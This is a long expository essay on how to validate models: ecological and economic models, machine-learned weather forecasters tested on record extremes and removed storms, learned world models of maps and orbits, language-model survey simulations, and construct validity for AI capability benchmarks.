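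Caswell's verdict assumes that observations can refute a model as they refute a hypothesis, and ecologists disagreed about that. Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that a mathematical model is neither a hypothesis nor a theory. In Levins's view, all models are both true and false because they leave out a great deal, and a good model generates testable hypotheses about important problems. C. S. Holling argued in 1978 that models are hypotheses, which scientists can falsify but not prove. For Holling, the purpose of testing is to find the limits of a model's credibility by putting it at risk of failure. Each test the model passes adds to people's confidence, although it may fail the next one. Rykiel reviewed the debate after more than twenty years and found it unresolved.

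Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* offers a way to settle most of this disagreement, building on an idea from the philosopher Ronald Giere. A model is not itself a hypothesis, but a scientist can hypothesize that it resembles a target system in certain respects. "Model B resembles this herd in its growth curve" is true, but "Model B resembles this herd in how crowding limits it" is false. So Levins was right about the equations, and Holling was right about the claims people make with them.

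Weisberg also proposes a way to measure resemblance. In simplified form it is:

similarity = weight of shared features / (weight of shared features + weight of unshared features)

The features include both what a system does and the mechanisms behind it. Suppose Model B shares three features with the real herd: its growth curve, its plateau and its response to hunting. Only the herd has a link from crowding to births, and only the model has a link from crowding to deaths. If all five features have equal weight, the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. If each of the two mechanisms counts five times as much as each of the other features, it falls to 3/13, or about 0.23.

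The weights depend on the scientist's purpose. For a "how-possibly" explanation, which shows one way something could have come about, Weisberg gives mechanisms no weight, and Model B scores 1 on these features. A minimal model is meant to isolate one or a few of the main causes, so everything in it has to be present in the target, but the target may contain much else. Model A could be a good minimal model even if hard winters also killed some of the deer.

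These scores should not be taken too literally, because they depend on how the modeller divides up the features. If the modeller replaced "growth curve" with ten separate yearly herd sizes, the equal-weight score for Model B would rise from 0.6 to 12/14, or about 0.86, though nothing about the deer had changed. Weisberg also accepts that scientists are unlikely to have a weight for every feature. The list of features is more useful than the total, since it shows where two models differ.

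Levins also suggested that people working with models known to be false build several with different simplifications and trust the results they share. The effect of extra hunting is the same in Models A and B, so it does not depend on whether crowding acts on births or deaths. But both models ignore hard winters and the ages of the deer, and their agreement cannot rule out an error caused by these shared omissions.

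### Which parts the purpose requires

Economists worked out how a model's purpose determines the structure it needs. In a 1953 essay on measurement for policy and prediction, Jacob Marschak imagined a monopoly deciding how much of a taxed product to make. If the tax stays the same, the firm can find the most profitable output from its past output and profits, without separating the effects of demand and tax. If the tax changes, the old relation between output and profit no longer holds, and the firm needs to know something about how demand and the tax produced it.

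Marschak concluded that a decision-maker needs only part of a structural model: the parameters, or combinations of parameters, that the decision depends on and that the new policy will leave unchanged. The economist James Heckman later called this principle Marschak's maxim. To set hunting quotas, the agency needs only births minus deaths, which it can get from the herd counts, but to decide on the darts it needs births and deaths separately.

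In 1976 Robert Lucas gave a further reason why old relations can fail. The large economic models of the time contained relations estimated from past behaviour, such as how much people spend out of their income. But people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the relations used to predict its effects. For example, a government might notice that unemployment had been lower when inflation was high and decide to keep inflation high permanently. Once workers and firms expected high inflation, they would build it into their wages and prices, and unemployment might not fall. Lucas accepted that these models could forecast well in the short term, but denied that this was evidence that they were useful for comparing policies.

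The same thing could happen to the deer model if hunters changed their behaviour. Suppose a modeller has found a steady relation between the size of the herd and the number of deer shot each week. If the agency then announces that the season will close once the quota is filled, hunters may all rush out in the first few days, and the old relation will not predict how many deer they shoot.

Lucas's argument shows that a relation may change after an intervention, but not by how much, and a small change in policy might barely affect it. A parameter that a modeller calls structural may also change. For instance, female deer that don't have to rear fawns might live longer. The darts would then lower the death rate as well as the birth rate, and the herd would settle above 750 even if Model A were right about crowding.

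Marschak's principle applies to research too. If a biologist wants to test whether crowding lowers births, the model's purpose includes getting the mechanism right. The herd counts can't help with that test because they are equally probable under Models A and B, so the biologist's performance criteria, in Rykiel's sense, would have to include something that depends on the mechanism, such as the number of fawns.

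This removes much of the disagreement between people who define validity by structure and people who define it by performance. It also explains why the choice of standard matters most in such research. A forecaster gets good forecasts from Model B until someone does something that affects births and deaths differently. But a biologist who takes the same good fit as evidence that crowding kills deer has already drawn a false conclusion, and more herd counts will not correct it.

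### Testing a model against several patterns

A modeller who cannot observe a mechanism directly can still look for several of its effects. In pattern-oriented modelling, modellers use each observed pattern to rule out some of the candidate mechanisms. Populations of small mammals such as voles rise and fall in striking cycles, but *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model* notes that the cycles alone are usually not informative enough to identify their cause. Ecologists can learn more from how the cycles vary with weather, latitude and type of predator, and from how the animals behave when they are crowded or scarce.

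Weisberg describes two models of the beech forests that once covered much of central Europe, where patches of different ages and species grew side by side. Christian Wissel's 1992 model divides a forest into squares that pass from open ground to birch, then mixed woodland, then mature beech. When an old beech falls, the tree to its north is exposed to strong sun and may die as well. This rule turns a random arrangement of squares into a patchy one. The later BEFORE model adds four height layers and occasional storms that topple the tallest trees, and also produces patches.

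So patchiness alone cannot show which of these processes matters in a real forest. The BEFORE model also predicts that neighbouring areas will go through the stages of growth together while the forest as a whole does not, because a storm damages neighbouring trees at the same time. It further predicts that the effects of an extreme storm will remain detectable for about 100 years. The Wissel model could not have predicted this because it does not include storms. Foresters can look for these patterns, and finding them would support the storm mechanism.

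The patterns can be qualitative. Grimm and colleagues described a model of nomadic herdsmen in northern Cameroon who negotiate with farmers for grazing land. In one version the herdsmen consider only the cost, while in the other they remember which farmers agreed or refused in the past. Only the version with memory reproduced the social networks that real herdsmen keep up across many villages.

A modeller can defeat the purpose of the method by writing the pattern into the model's rules. Rademacher and colleagues gave their BEFORE model a structure that allowed patches and local cycles to appear but did not force them to. Modellers may also test only for the patterns they already had in mind, so *Beyond Corroboration* recommends looking for unexpected ones as well.

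How many patterns a model should match depends on its use. According to *Three questions to ask before using model outputs for decision support*, a model for demonstration may only have to show that an equilibrium exists. A model for understanding concentrates on one or a few mechanisms and how they help produce an observed pattern. The article's standard is strictest for prediction, though Friedman might have expected the opposite. Models for prediction should match sets of patterns quantitatively and at different scales. People often want predictions for conditions outside the record, and a model that matches many different patterns is less likely to have succeeded with the wrong mechanism.

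### The models that remain

Matching several patterns reduces the number of rival models, but rarely to one. Suppose the rangers had counted 300 births a year at the plateau instead of 100 or 500. That would rule out Model A and Model B, but two other models would match the count and produce the same population curve as before.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Births per deer per year | 0.5 − 0.0002N | 0.7 − 0.0004N |
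| Deaths per deer per year | 0.1 + 0.0002N | 0.3 |
| Births a year in a herd of 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Births a year in a herd of 200 | 92 | 124 |
| Herd size after the darts halve the birth rate | 500 | 250 |

Crowding affects both births and deaths in Model C, but only births in Model D. The population curve and the births at the plateau cannot distinguish the models. Records of births from when the herd was small could, if they were accurate enough. If the rangers counted 108 fawns in a herd of 200, with a margin of error of 20, the count would fit both models.

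The hydrologist Keith Beven calls this equifinality. Beven argued that many sets of parameters, and often different model structures, will fit the data from a real river basin about equally well, and that hydrologists should stop looking for a single best one. This is a practical form of underdetermination, caused by having few and inexact measurements. In 1992 Beven and Andrew Binley published a method for working with it. The modeller runs the model with thousands of randomly chosen sets of parameters, discards the sets that fit too badly, and makes predictions with the rest, giving more weight to those that fit better.

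Somebody still has to decide how poor a fit to reject, just as somebody had to set the 10 per cent limit for the deer forecasts. A strict limit may discard a good model because the data contain errors, and a loose one keeps so many models that the predictions become vague. The method also considers only the kinds of model the modeller thought to include. For example, old females might stop breeding and the proportion of old females might change, but none of the four deer models represents that.

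How much the remaining uncertainty matters to the agency depends on the decision. Models C and D give identical forecasts for any hunting quota, so the agency can set quotas without choosing between them. For the darts, Model C forecasts a herd of 500 and Model D forecasts 250. If a herd of 250 would be too small to survive a hard winter, the agency has good reason to improve the fawn counts, or try the darts on a few does, before treating half the does.

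## Learned models that predict well without the known mechanism

In each of the four deer models, a modeller wrote down how crowding affects births and deaths, but nobody writes down the mechanism of a machine-learned model. Its builder chooses a general-purpose program, usually a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the output matches a large set of examples. A network that predicts well may have learned the right structure, or it may produce the same answers in some other way. Scientists can best tell which has happened when they already know the structure, as they do for the physics of air, a street map and the law of gravity.

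### Weather forecasts learned from data

A physics-based weather model solves equations for the motion of the air on a supercomputer. A learned weather model takes the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, and forecasters feed each output back in to predict further ahead. Developers usually train it on data from 1979 onwards in ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physical model. Some physics therefore enters through the data, though developers don't build the equations into the network.

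On average, the learned models now forecast better. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two of them, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, here 50 or more, whose spread shows how uncertain the weather is. Each ensemble gets a larger penalty the less probability it puts near the temperature that occurred, and the comparison is:

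skill = 1 − (average penalty of the learned model / average penalty of the physics-based model)

In three-day forecasts of land temperatures in 2022, WeatherNext 2 had a skill of 25 per cent and GenCast 17 per cent. A standard statistical correction improved the physics-based ensemble by 14 per cent, but it was still less skilful than either learned model.

A model's average accuracy reveals little about how well it forecasts rare weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested forecasts of every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a place on land broke its 1979–2017 record for that month, including 162,751 cases of heat. The European Centre's physics-based model beat three learned models at nearly every lead time. The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the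 margin by which the record was broken, which Zhang and colleagues took as strong evidence of a structural problem with extrapolation.

Two studies from October 2026 dispute this reading. The learned models in the April test each gave a single forecast, and their training rewarded them for forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42°C, and the record is 39°C. The forecast rewarded by this training is the average, which is also 39°C. If the temperature reaches 40°C, it breaks the record by one degree and the forecast is one degree too low. At 42°C, both differences are three degrees. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even if the forecaster knows the exact probabilities.

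An ensemble avoids this problem because it can give some probability to 42. Wessel and colleagues found that 39 to 45 per cent of record temperatures lay above every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for GenCast. These results depend heavily on the reference data. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 cases of record heat, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. The learned models lost much of their advantage when compared against ERA5. They came out ahead again when compared against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, although even the learned ensembles missed about half of the station records.

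Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, raised the threshold step by step beyond the old records. In two-day forecasts of the most extreme heat, four learned ensembles had penalties 55 to 62 per cent lower than the physics-based one. But only 28 cases were that hot, and WeatherNext 2 forecast those cases worse than the physics-based ensemble did. Its penalty was lower because it gave little probability to extreme heat that never occurred, whereas the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often. In ten-day forecasts of the most extreme winds, three of the four learned ensembles did worse than the physics-based one.

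This evidence supports using learned ensembles to warn of record heat a few days ahead, though both studies cover only one year. It is weaker evidence about whether the models can extrapolate, because a record for one place may be ordinary weather somewhere else in the training data. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not settle that question.

### Storms removed from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, made sure their test storms were new to the model. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event that is absent from the record. They trained FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, from scratch on five versions of the ERA5 data, with five random starts for each. They tested the 25 networks on 20 tropical cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all in Category 5, the strongest class.

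| What the researchers removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping all strong tropical cyclones | About the same |
| Strong tropical cyclones (roughly Categories 3–5) everywhere | Far too weak |
| Strong tropical cyclones in the Western Pacific only | Some skill in the Western Pacific |
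| Strong tropical cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Some skill in the North Atlantic |

A storm is stronger when the pressure at its centre is lower, and the Category 5 storms fell below 970 hectopascals. Forecasts from the networks trained without strong tropical cyclones barely fell below 980. When these networks started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, they forecast that it would weaken. Yet they forecast global weather and storm paths as well as the other networks did, so the usual scores would not have revealed this failure.

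The last two rows show that the networks could apply what they had learned in one ocean to another. Strong storms outside the tropics remained in every training set and had equally low pressures, but they did not help. They form by a different process and have a different relation between wind and pressure.

Sun and colleagues also checked a physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds circling a tropical cyclone nearly satisfy:

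g × (rise in Z per metre outward) = V²/r + f × V

Here V is the wind speed, r the distance from the storm's centre, Z the height at which the air has a given pressure, g the strength of gravity and f a measure of the effect of the earth's rotation. The ERA5 storms follow this law. The forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the network had trained on strong storms. The networks trained on the full data still forecast the strengthening of Category 5 storms fairly well, even though their winds and pressures were inconsistent with the law. Since both groups of networks violated the law, the violation cannot explain why the networks trained without strong storms failed.

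The study covers one model and one kind of weather, because retraining is expensive. Its prediction that newer models share the weakness is a reasonable guess, but tests on recent storms cannot confirm or refute it unless someone first removes similar storms from the training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) did not do this, but it does show progress in forecasting ordinary storms. For about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave more probability to the storm's real position than the physics-based ensemble did. However, it underestimated peak winds in forecasts for the first several days. An emergency planner therefore has good reason to use FGN to predict a storm's path, less reason to use it for wind strength, and little reason yet to use it for a storm stronger than any on record.

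### Physical experiments on learned weather models

Other tests favour the learned models. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four classic experiments on Pangu-Weather, starting from conditions unlike anything in its training data. When they added a steady source of heat in the tropics, the model produced the pattern of winds and waves that theory predicts. When they added an area of low pressure over the subtropical Atlantic, it grew into a hurricane if it was deep enough. It did not grow into one when they removed all the moisture from the air. Real hurricanes get their energy from moisture, so the model responded correctly when they removed a cause.

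*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) reports a similar success with FuXi, another learned model. The researchers used FuXi to find the small disturbances that most change a tropical cyclone forecast. When they put the same disturbances into a physics-based model, the disturbances also grew more than the alternatives.

The results are different for very small disturbances. In the real atmosphere, tiny errors grow fastest and spread to larger scales, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that learned weather models lack this "butterfly effect". They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase information about the past, and a physics-based simulation run backwards soon becomes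 unstable. Their network was skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities, and much of the models' accuracy, to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The network learns the average effect of these motions without the errors they introduce. Pangu-Weather has several networks with different time steps, and the one with a 24-hour step gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one with a one-hour step showed error growth more like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Some of that loss may come from feeding the output back 24 times as often. A forecaster should still prefer the 24-hour network, even though its error growth is less realistic, but a physicist studying the limits of prediction should not treat that slow growth as a fact about the atmosphere.

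### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

A street map is a simpler test than the atmosphere because the right answer is fully known. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the kind used in chatbots on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, without giving them a map. Almost every next turn the networks generated was legal.

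But many intersections allow the same turns, so a network can confuse two intersections and still propose a legal turn. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared pairs of routes. If two routes to the same destination have reached the same intersection, the network should accept the same continuations for both. If they have reached different intersections, it should accept some continuations for one and not the other. Networks trained on efficient routes often failed both tests. The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by one network's directions and found impossible streets, including some that passed over others.

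The faults mattered as soon as a journey went off course. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of a network's turns with other legal turns, the share of journeys it completed fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. A network trained on random wandering did much better, probably because its training data included drivers in many unusual places. So this kind of network can learn a more usable map, but predicting legal next turns is poor evidence that it has. Such predictions support using the network for a driver who follows every instruction, but not for one who meets a closed road. The method applies only to systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules, such as maps and board games.

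In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues turned to gravity. They trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they gave it some further training on the forces acting on planets, to see whether it would arrive at Newton's law:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the star and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The network predicted the forces badly. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they got a nonsensical one, and it was different for each sample of solar systems. A simple predictor given the true masses and positions did recover Newton's law.

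A circular orbit shows how good predictions can come without the law. If positions are arrows from the star and the planet moves through 10 degrees at each step, then:

next position = 1.97 × current position − previous position

The number 1.97 is twice the cosine of 10 degrees, and a network can work it out from earlier positions. The rule would be just as accurate if gravity weakened with distance in some other way. The orbit of a planet much lighter than its star also hardly depends on the planet's mass, although the force does. A network that sees only positions may therefore lack information that the simple predictor had, which could explain part of its failure. The weak dependence on mass is another reason why accurate orbits can't show that the network has learned the right law, much as counts of the herd could not separate births from deaths. Accurate orbits do support using the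 network to predict positions in similar solar systems.

Vafa and colleagues can only test for a law they specify in advance. A negative result shows that the network does not use Newton's law for the new task, but it does not show what the network uses instead.

### Language models as simulated people

Nobody has an equation for how people answer a survey, so researchers who simulate people with language models have less to check their simulations against. They describe a person to the model, ask it to answer as that person would, and compare its answers with those of real people.

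In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85. This is good evidence for using such a model to choose which of several messages to test first. The correlation does not show that the predicted effects are the right size, because predictions that were all double the actual effects would still correlate perfectly.

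Predicting individuals is harder. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), by Peng and colleagues, used 19 studies to compare real people with "digital twins", simulations based on detailed information about each person. The twins' answers were 75 per cent accurate, but their correlation with the real answers was only about 0.2. Accuracy can be high despite a low correlation when people's answers vary little. If nearly everyone chooses 3 or 4 on a five-point scale, predicting 3.5 for everyone is close for nearly everyone but doesn't distinguish those who chose 3 from those who chose 4. Simulations that used only demographic facts such as age and sex were just as accurate as the twins.

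A researcher who also has some real answers can correct the simulated ones. Broska, Howes and van Loon proposed a version of this in *The Mixed Subjects Design*. In its simplest form:

estimate = average of all simulated answers + average of (real answer − simulated answer) for the people surveyed

Suppose a language model simulates the answers of 10,000 people, and 62 per cent of the simulated answers support a policy. A random sample of 500 of those people also answer for themselves. In that sample, 60 per cent of the simulated answers and 51 per cent of the real ones are in favour. The model overstates support by 9 points there, so the corrected estimate for the whole group is 62 − 9, or 53 per cent. This works even if the model does not resemble a human mind. Poor simulated answers make the estimate less precise, but the real answers keep it from being systematically wrong.

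The most ambitious simulations let many such agents interact, to study how rumours spread or how groups become hostile. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed this work in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* They found that many studies relied entirely on people's judgement that the agents were believable, what Rykiel called face validity. Even the most rigorous studies did not adequately show operational validity. Larooij and Törnberg think language models may make the old problems of social simulation worse, because researchers cannot see why the agents act as they do.

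For example, suppose simulated users of a social network split into two hostile camps. The rules of the network may have driven them apart, or the language model may be reproducing descriptions of hostile camps from its training data. The simulation would match real data on polarization either way. A researcher could make the same rule change in the simulation and in a real experiment. If simulated and real users responded alike, that would be some evidence for using the simulation to compare rules. Without such a test, these simulations can suggest hypotheses, but their results are not evidence about why real people divide.

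### Equally accurate models that disagree

A pollster who tracks opinion with a language model's simulated answers is using the model as a measuring instrument. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, argues that instruments need "measurement stability", which ordinary tests of prediction leave out. This means that learned models that are all acceptable under the same training and testing procedure should give the same measurement for the same observation.

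Suppose two learned thermometers measure true temperatures of 10 and 30 degrees. The first reads 11 and 29, and the second reads 9 and 31. Both are off by one degree each time, so their average error is the same. But the first shows a rise of 18 degrees and the second a rise of 22. Either is accurate enough for someone deciding whether to wear a coat, but a scientist studying the rise would get a result more than a fifth larger with the second.

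Žliobaitė demonstrated the problem with real data from an air-quality station. Two simple models estimated temperature from humidity readings and different chemical sensors. On data from a later period, the models had similar errors, uncertainty estimates of similar quality, and about equal robustness to added noise. Yet the difference between their estimates changed systematically with the true temperature. Žliobaitė chose the sensors for the demonstration, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

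Comparing two models does not show which is wrong when they disagree, or prove that either is right when they agree. Zhang and colleagues found that the learned weather models tended to err on the same events, possibly because they were trained on the same data. Žliobaitė accepts that unstable models may still predict very well, and objects only to treating their output as measurements.

Wang (2026), in *When Does AI for PDEs Yield Scientific Evidence?*, tested a related difference, between how accurate a solver is overall and whether its output supports a specific claim. PDEs, or partial differential equations, describe how quantities such as the height of water vary over space and time. Researchers usually rank learned solvers by how closely their output matches a reference solution. Wang took two existing benchmarks that do this and added specific claims, for instance that water rises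 above a certain level in 20 to 30 per cent of an area. An output supports that claim only if a 95 per cent range around its estimate lies entirely within those limits. A solver with a range of 24 to 31 per cent leaves the claim undecided, while one with a range of 21 to 28 per cent supports it, even if the first solver is more accurate over the whole area.

In all three of Wang's main comparisons, the most accurate method was not the one that supported the most claims. The ranking by supported claims depended on how close the true value was to the claim's boundary, the location and direction of the errors, and how tightly the evidence limited the estimate. A different set of claims could favour a different method, so Wang limits the conclusion to the claims and standards of evidence fixed before the tests.

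## Three accounts of when a test measures a capability

Wang could state an exact claim about water levels before testing a solver. The claim that a language model can reason is harder to state exactly, because nobody can observe reasoning directly. Psychologists call an attribute inferred from behaviour a construct, and have argued for seventy years about when a test score measures one.

Suppose a language model solves 90 of the 100 problems in a benchmark that its makers call a reasoning test. Half the problems are number sequences and half are logical syllogisms. Some users don't need to know whether the score measures reasoning. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) points out that an employer may use a block test if the score predicts something the employer cares about, even if that isn't the ability to manipulate blocks. A tax firm could likewise check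 whether language models with higher benchmark scores make fewer mistakes on tax forms. If they do, the benchmark has predictive validity for that job.

That result is little help in predicting performance on a task nobody has checked. Counsellors often have to predict how a person will behave in a new situation, and Cronbach and Meehl observe that they use a general concept such as anxiety to do it. People do the same when they take a high score to mean that a language model can reason and then trust the model with a legal problem. They need construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the named construct.

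### A network of predictions

A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term "construct validity" in the early 1950s. Cronbach and Meehl, who both sat on the committee, then published their own explanation of it. In their view, saying what a construct such as anxiety is means stating the laws in which it occurs. Some laws connect anxiety to other constructs, and others connect it to things people can observe. They called the system of laws a nomological network, after the Greek word for law, and required at least some of its laws to involve observations.

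The network generates predictions that researchers can test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. A psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, but a critic could reply that it measures academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. If the test measured ambition, the scores should correlate with social class and career aims. They hardly do, so the critic's reading becomes unlikely.

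Correlations can also put bounds on how much of the variation in test scores the construct explains, because the square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a researcher defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that takes some creativity, Cronbach and Meehl would tentatively put the relevant share at 36 per cent or more, so the true share seems to lie between 36 and 84 per cent.

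Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, works out what this approach would require for reasoning in language models. Researchers would draw up the network before writing any test problems. Freiesleben starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which treats reasoning as a broad capability made up of narrow tasks, such as continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning. In his example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Researchers would next build a benchmark for each task and check it, for instance by testing whether scores on two independently written sequence benchmarks correlate strongly. They would then combine the task scores into a weighted average and check whether its correlations match the network's predictions. If they didn't match,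 researchers would have to change either the benchmarks or the network.

This evidence is hard to interpret because it comes from many models, and models with more training tend to be better at everything. Suppose reasoning scores correlate at 0.9 with the amount of training, and emotional-intelligence scores at 0.8. Training alone could then produce a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, between the two sets of scores. Researchers would have to compare models with similar amounts of training before drawing any conclusion.

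The correlations also would not reveal an exception. If 49 models work out their answers and one has memorized them from its training data, the correlations across all 50 will hardly change. Freiesleben requires that the test problems be independent of the models, but someone has to check this for each model separately.

Cronbach and Meehl admit that when a prediction fails, the correlation alone cannot show whether the fault lies in one of the tests or in the construct. Some studies from 2024 and 2025 suggested that language models could score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which conflicts with the theory developed for humans. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since their makers are only beginning to validate them carefully. Changing the network instead would change what "reasoning" means, and people who use a word differently cannot share a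 validation. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the first that a test does not measure aggressiveness and the second that it does.

### An argument from score to conclusion

Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a test's scores, not of the test itself. He described two ways an interpretation can go wrong. First, the test may be too narrow. If reasoning includes planning, for example, the benchmark of sequences and syllogisms leaves out part of it. Second, the scores may depend on something irrelevant. Difficult wording in a science test lowers the marks of poor readers, and a pupil who already knows the passage in a reading test gets too high a mark. A language model trained on the test problems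 scores too high for the same reason as that pupil.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick's example is skill in explaining mathematics, which may be irrelevant to mathematical knowledge but is part of what American mathematics teachers called "mathematical power".

Messick also included the social consequences of testing in validity. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, explains that the definition shared by three American professional associations also treats the interpretation and use of scores as one idea. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that these are separate concerns and that using one word for both has held the field back. Cizek's distinction is useful for AI because a score might measure reasoning very well and still be a poor reason to let a language model decide court cases.

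Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, is the main source for turning this view into a procedure. A researcher writes out every inference between the score and the conclusion, then evaluates the evidence for each. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt the procedure to machine learning and summarize it as:

M(F) ∧ A → I

The benchmark scores of a set of models F, written M(F), and the extra assumptions A must together imply the inference I. The researcher first defines the inference, then lists the conditions that would make it valid, collects evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. The researcher may need to repeat these steps several times.

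Applied to the language model that solved 90 problems, their scheme gives a series of increasingly ambitious claims.

| Inference | Claim about the language model | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | It would solve about 90 per cent of new problems of the same kinds | The problems were not in its training data, are a fair sample and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other reasoning benchmarks | Its performance survives changes in the problems and the scoring |
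| Conceptualization | It would do about as well on reasoning tasks in general | The problems cover what "reasoning tasks" means, and the scoring rewards success at them |
| Theorization | It has the capability to reason | A well-supported theory links reasoning to these tasks and to other capabilities |
| Decision | A firm should use it for a certain job | The benefits justify the choice, and it is fair and has no harmful wider effects |

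Even the first claim is less exact than it looks, because with only 100 problems the model's long-run success rate could be anywhere from about 83 to 95 per cent. People usually want to make the fourth claim, but no number of extra problems of the same kinds would establish it.

### What the ImageNet scores support

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the scheme to ImageNet, a benchmark in which a system sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.57 per cent in 2015, and researchers took this as evidence of progress in image classification generally.

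Researchers had reused the same test photographs for years, so they might have adapted their models to those photographs. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected a new set by the original method. The models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. The drop was smaller for newer, more accurate models, even though their developers had had the most opportunity to adapt them to the old photographs. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to small differences between how they and the original team had collected the photographs.

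The same pattern appeared on other image benchmarks. Error rates changed a great deal, and slight damage to a photograph could sharply reduce performance. But when Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet models on other classification tasks, the models ranked in almost exactly the same order as on ImageNet.

The scoring rule is harder to defend. Each photograph has one official label, although about a fifth have several plausible ones. To allow for this, the rule gives a model five guesses and counts a success if any matches the label. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" count as correct. The guesses "standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier" count as an error, even if the photograph shows a dog sitting in a street.

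Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the scores support claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how often a model will be wrong elsewhere. That is enough to track progress in engineering, but it wouldn't be enough for the claim about reasoning, because one language model can rank above another even if neither can reason.

A low score needs the same care. In a 2017 competition, 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out, using a long-running survey of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, not that such outcomes are inherently unpredictable. Researchers who later interviewed 40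 of the families found that one child got better grades than predicted because people outside her immediate family supported her, which the survey had not recorded. Similarly, a language model might fail a reasoning test because of an awkward answer format.

### An attribute that causes the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, offer a much simpler definition. A test validly measures an attribute when two conditions hold:

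(a) there really is such an attribute, and

(b) differences in it cause differences in the scores.

A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand. It would meet them even if nobody had collected any evidence that it did. The definition leaves out how the scores are used and how they correlate with other measures. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how the attribute affects the score.

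For the language model, this means showing that a capability to reason exists inside it and affects its score. A finished model does not vary, so researchers would have to vary it themselves. Interpretability research, the study of the computations inside neural networks, could help. Suppose researchers found a component that seemed to combine premises into a conclusion. They could weaken it and check whether the model solved fewer problems but still recalled facts and used grammar as well as before. They could also test whether the model used the same component on unfamiliar problems. If they instead blocked the recall of memorized answers and most of the score disappeared, the benchmark would mainly be measuring memory.

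An experiment can show that the component affects the score, but the researchers would still need a theory of reasoning to justify calling what the component does "reasoning". The causal account does not include such a theory.

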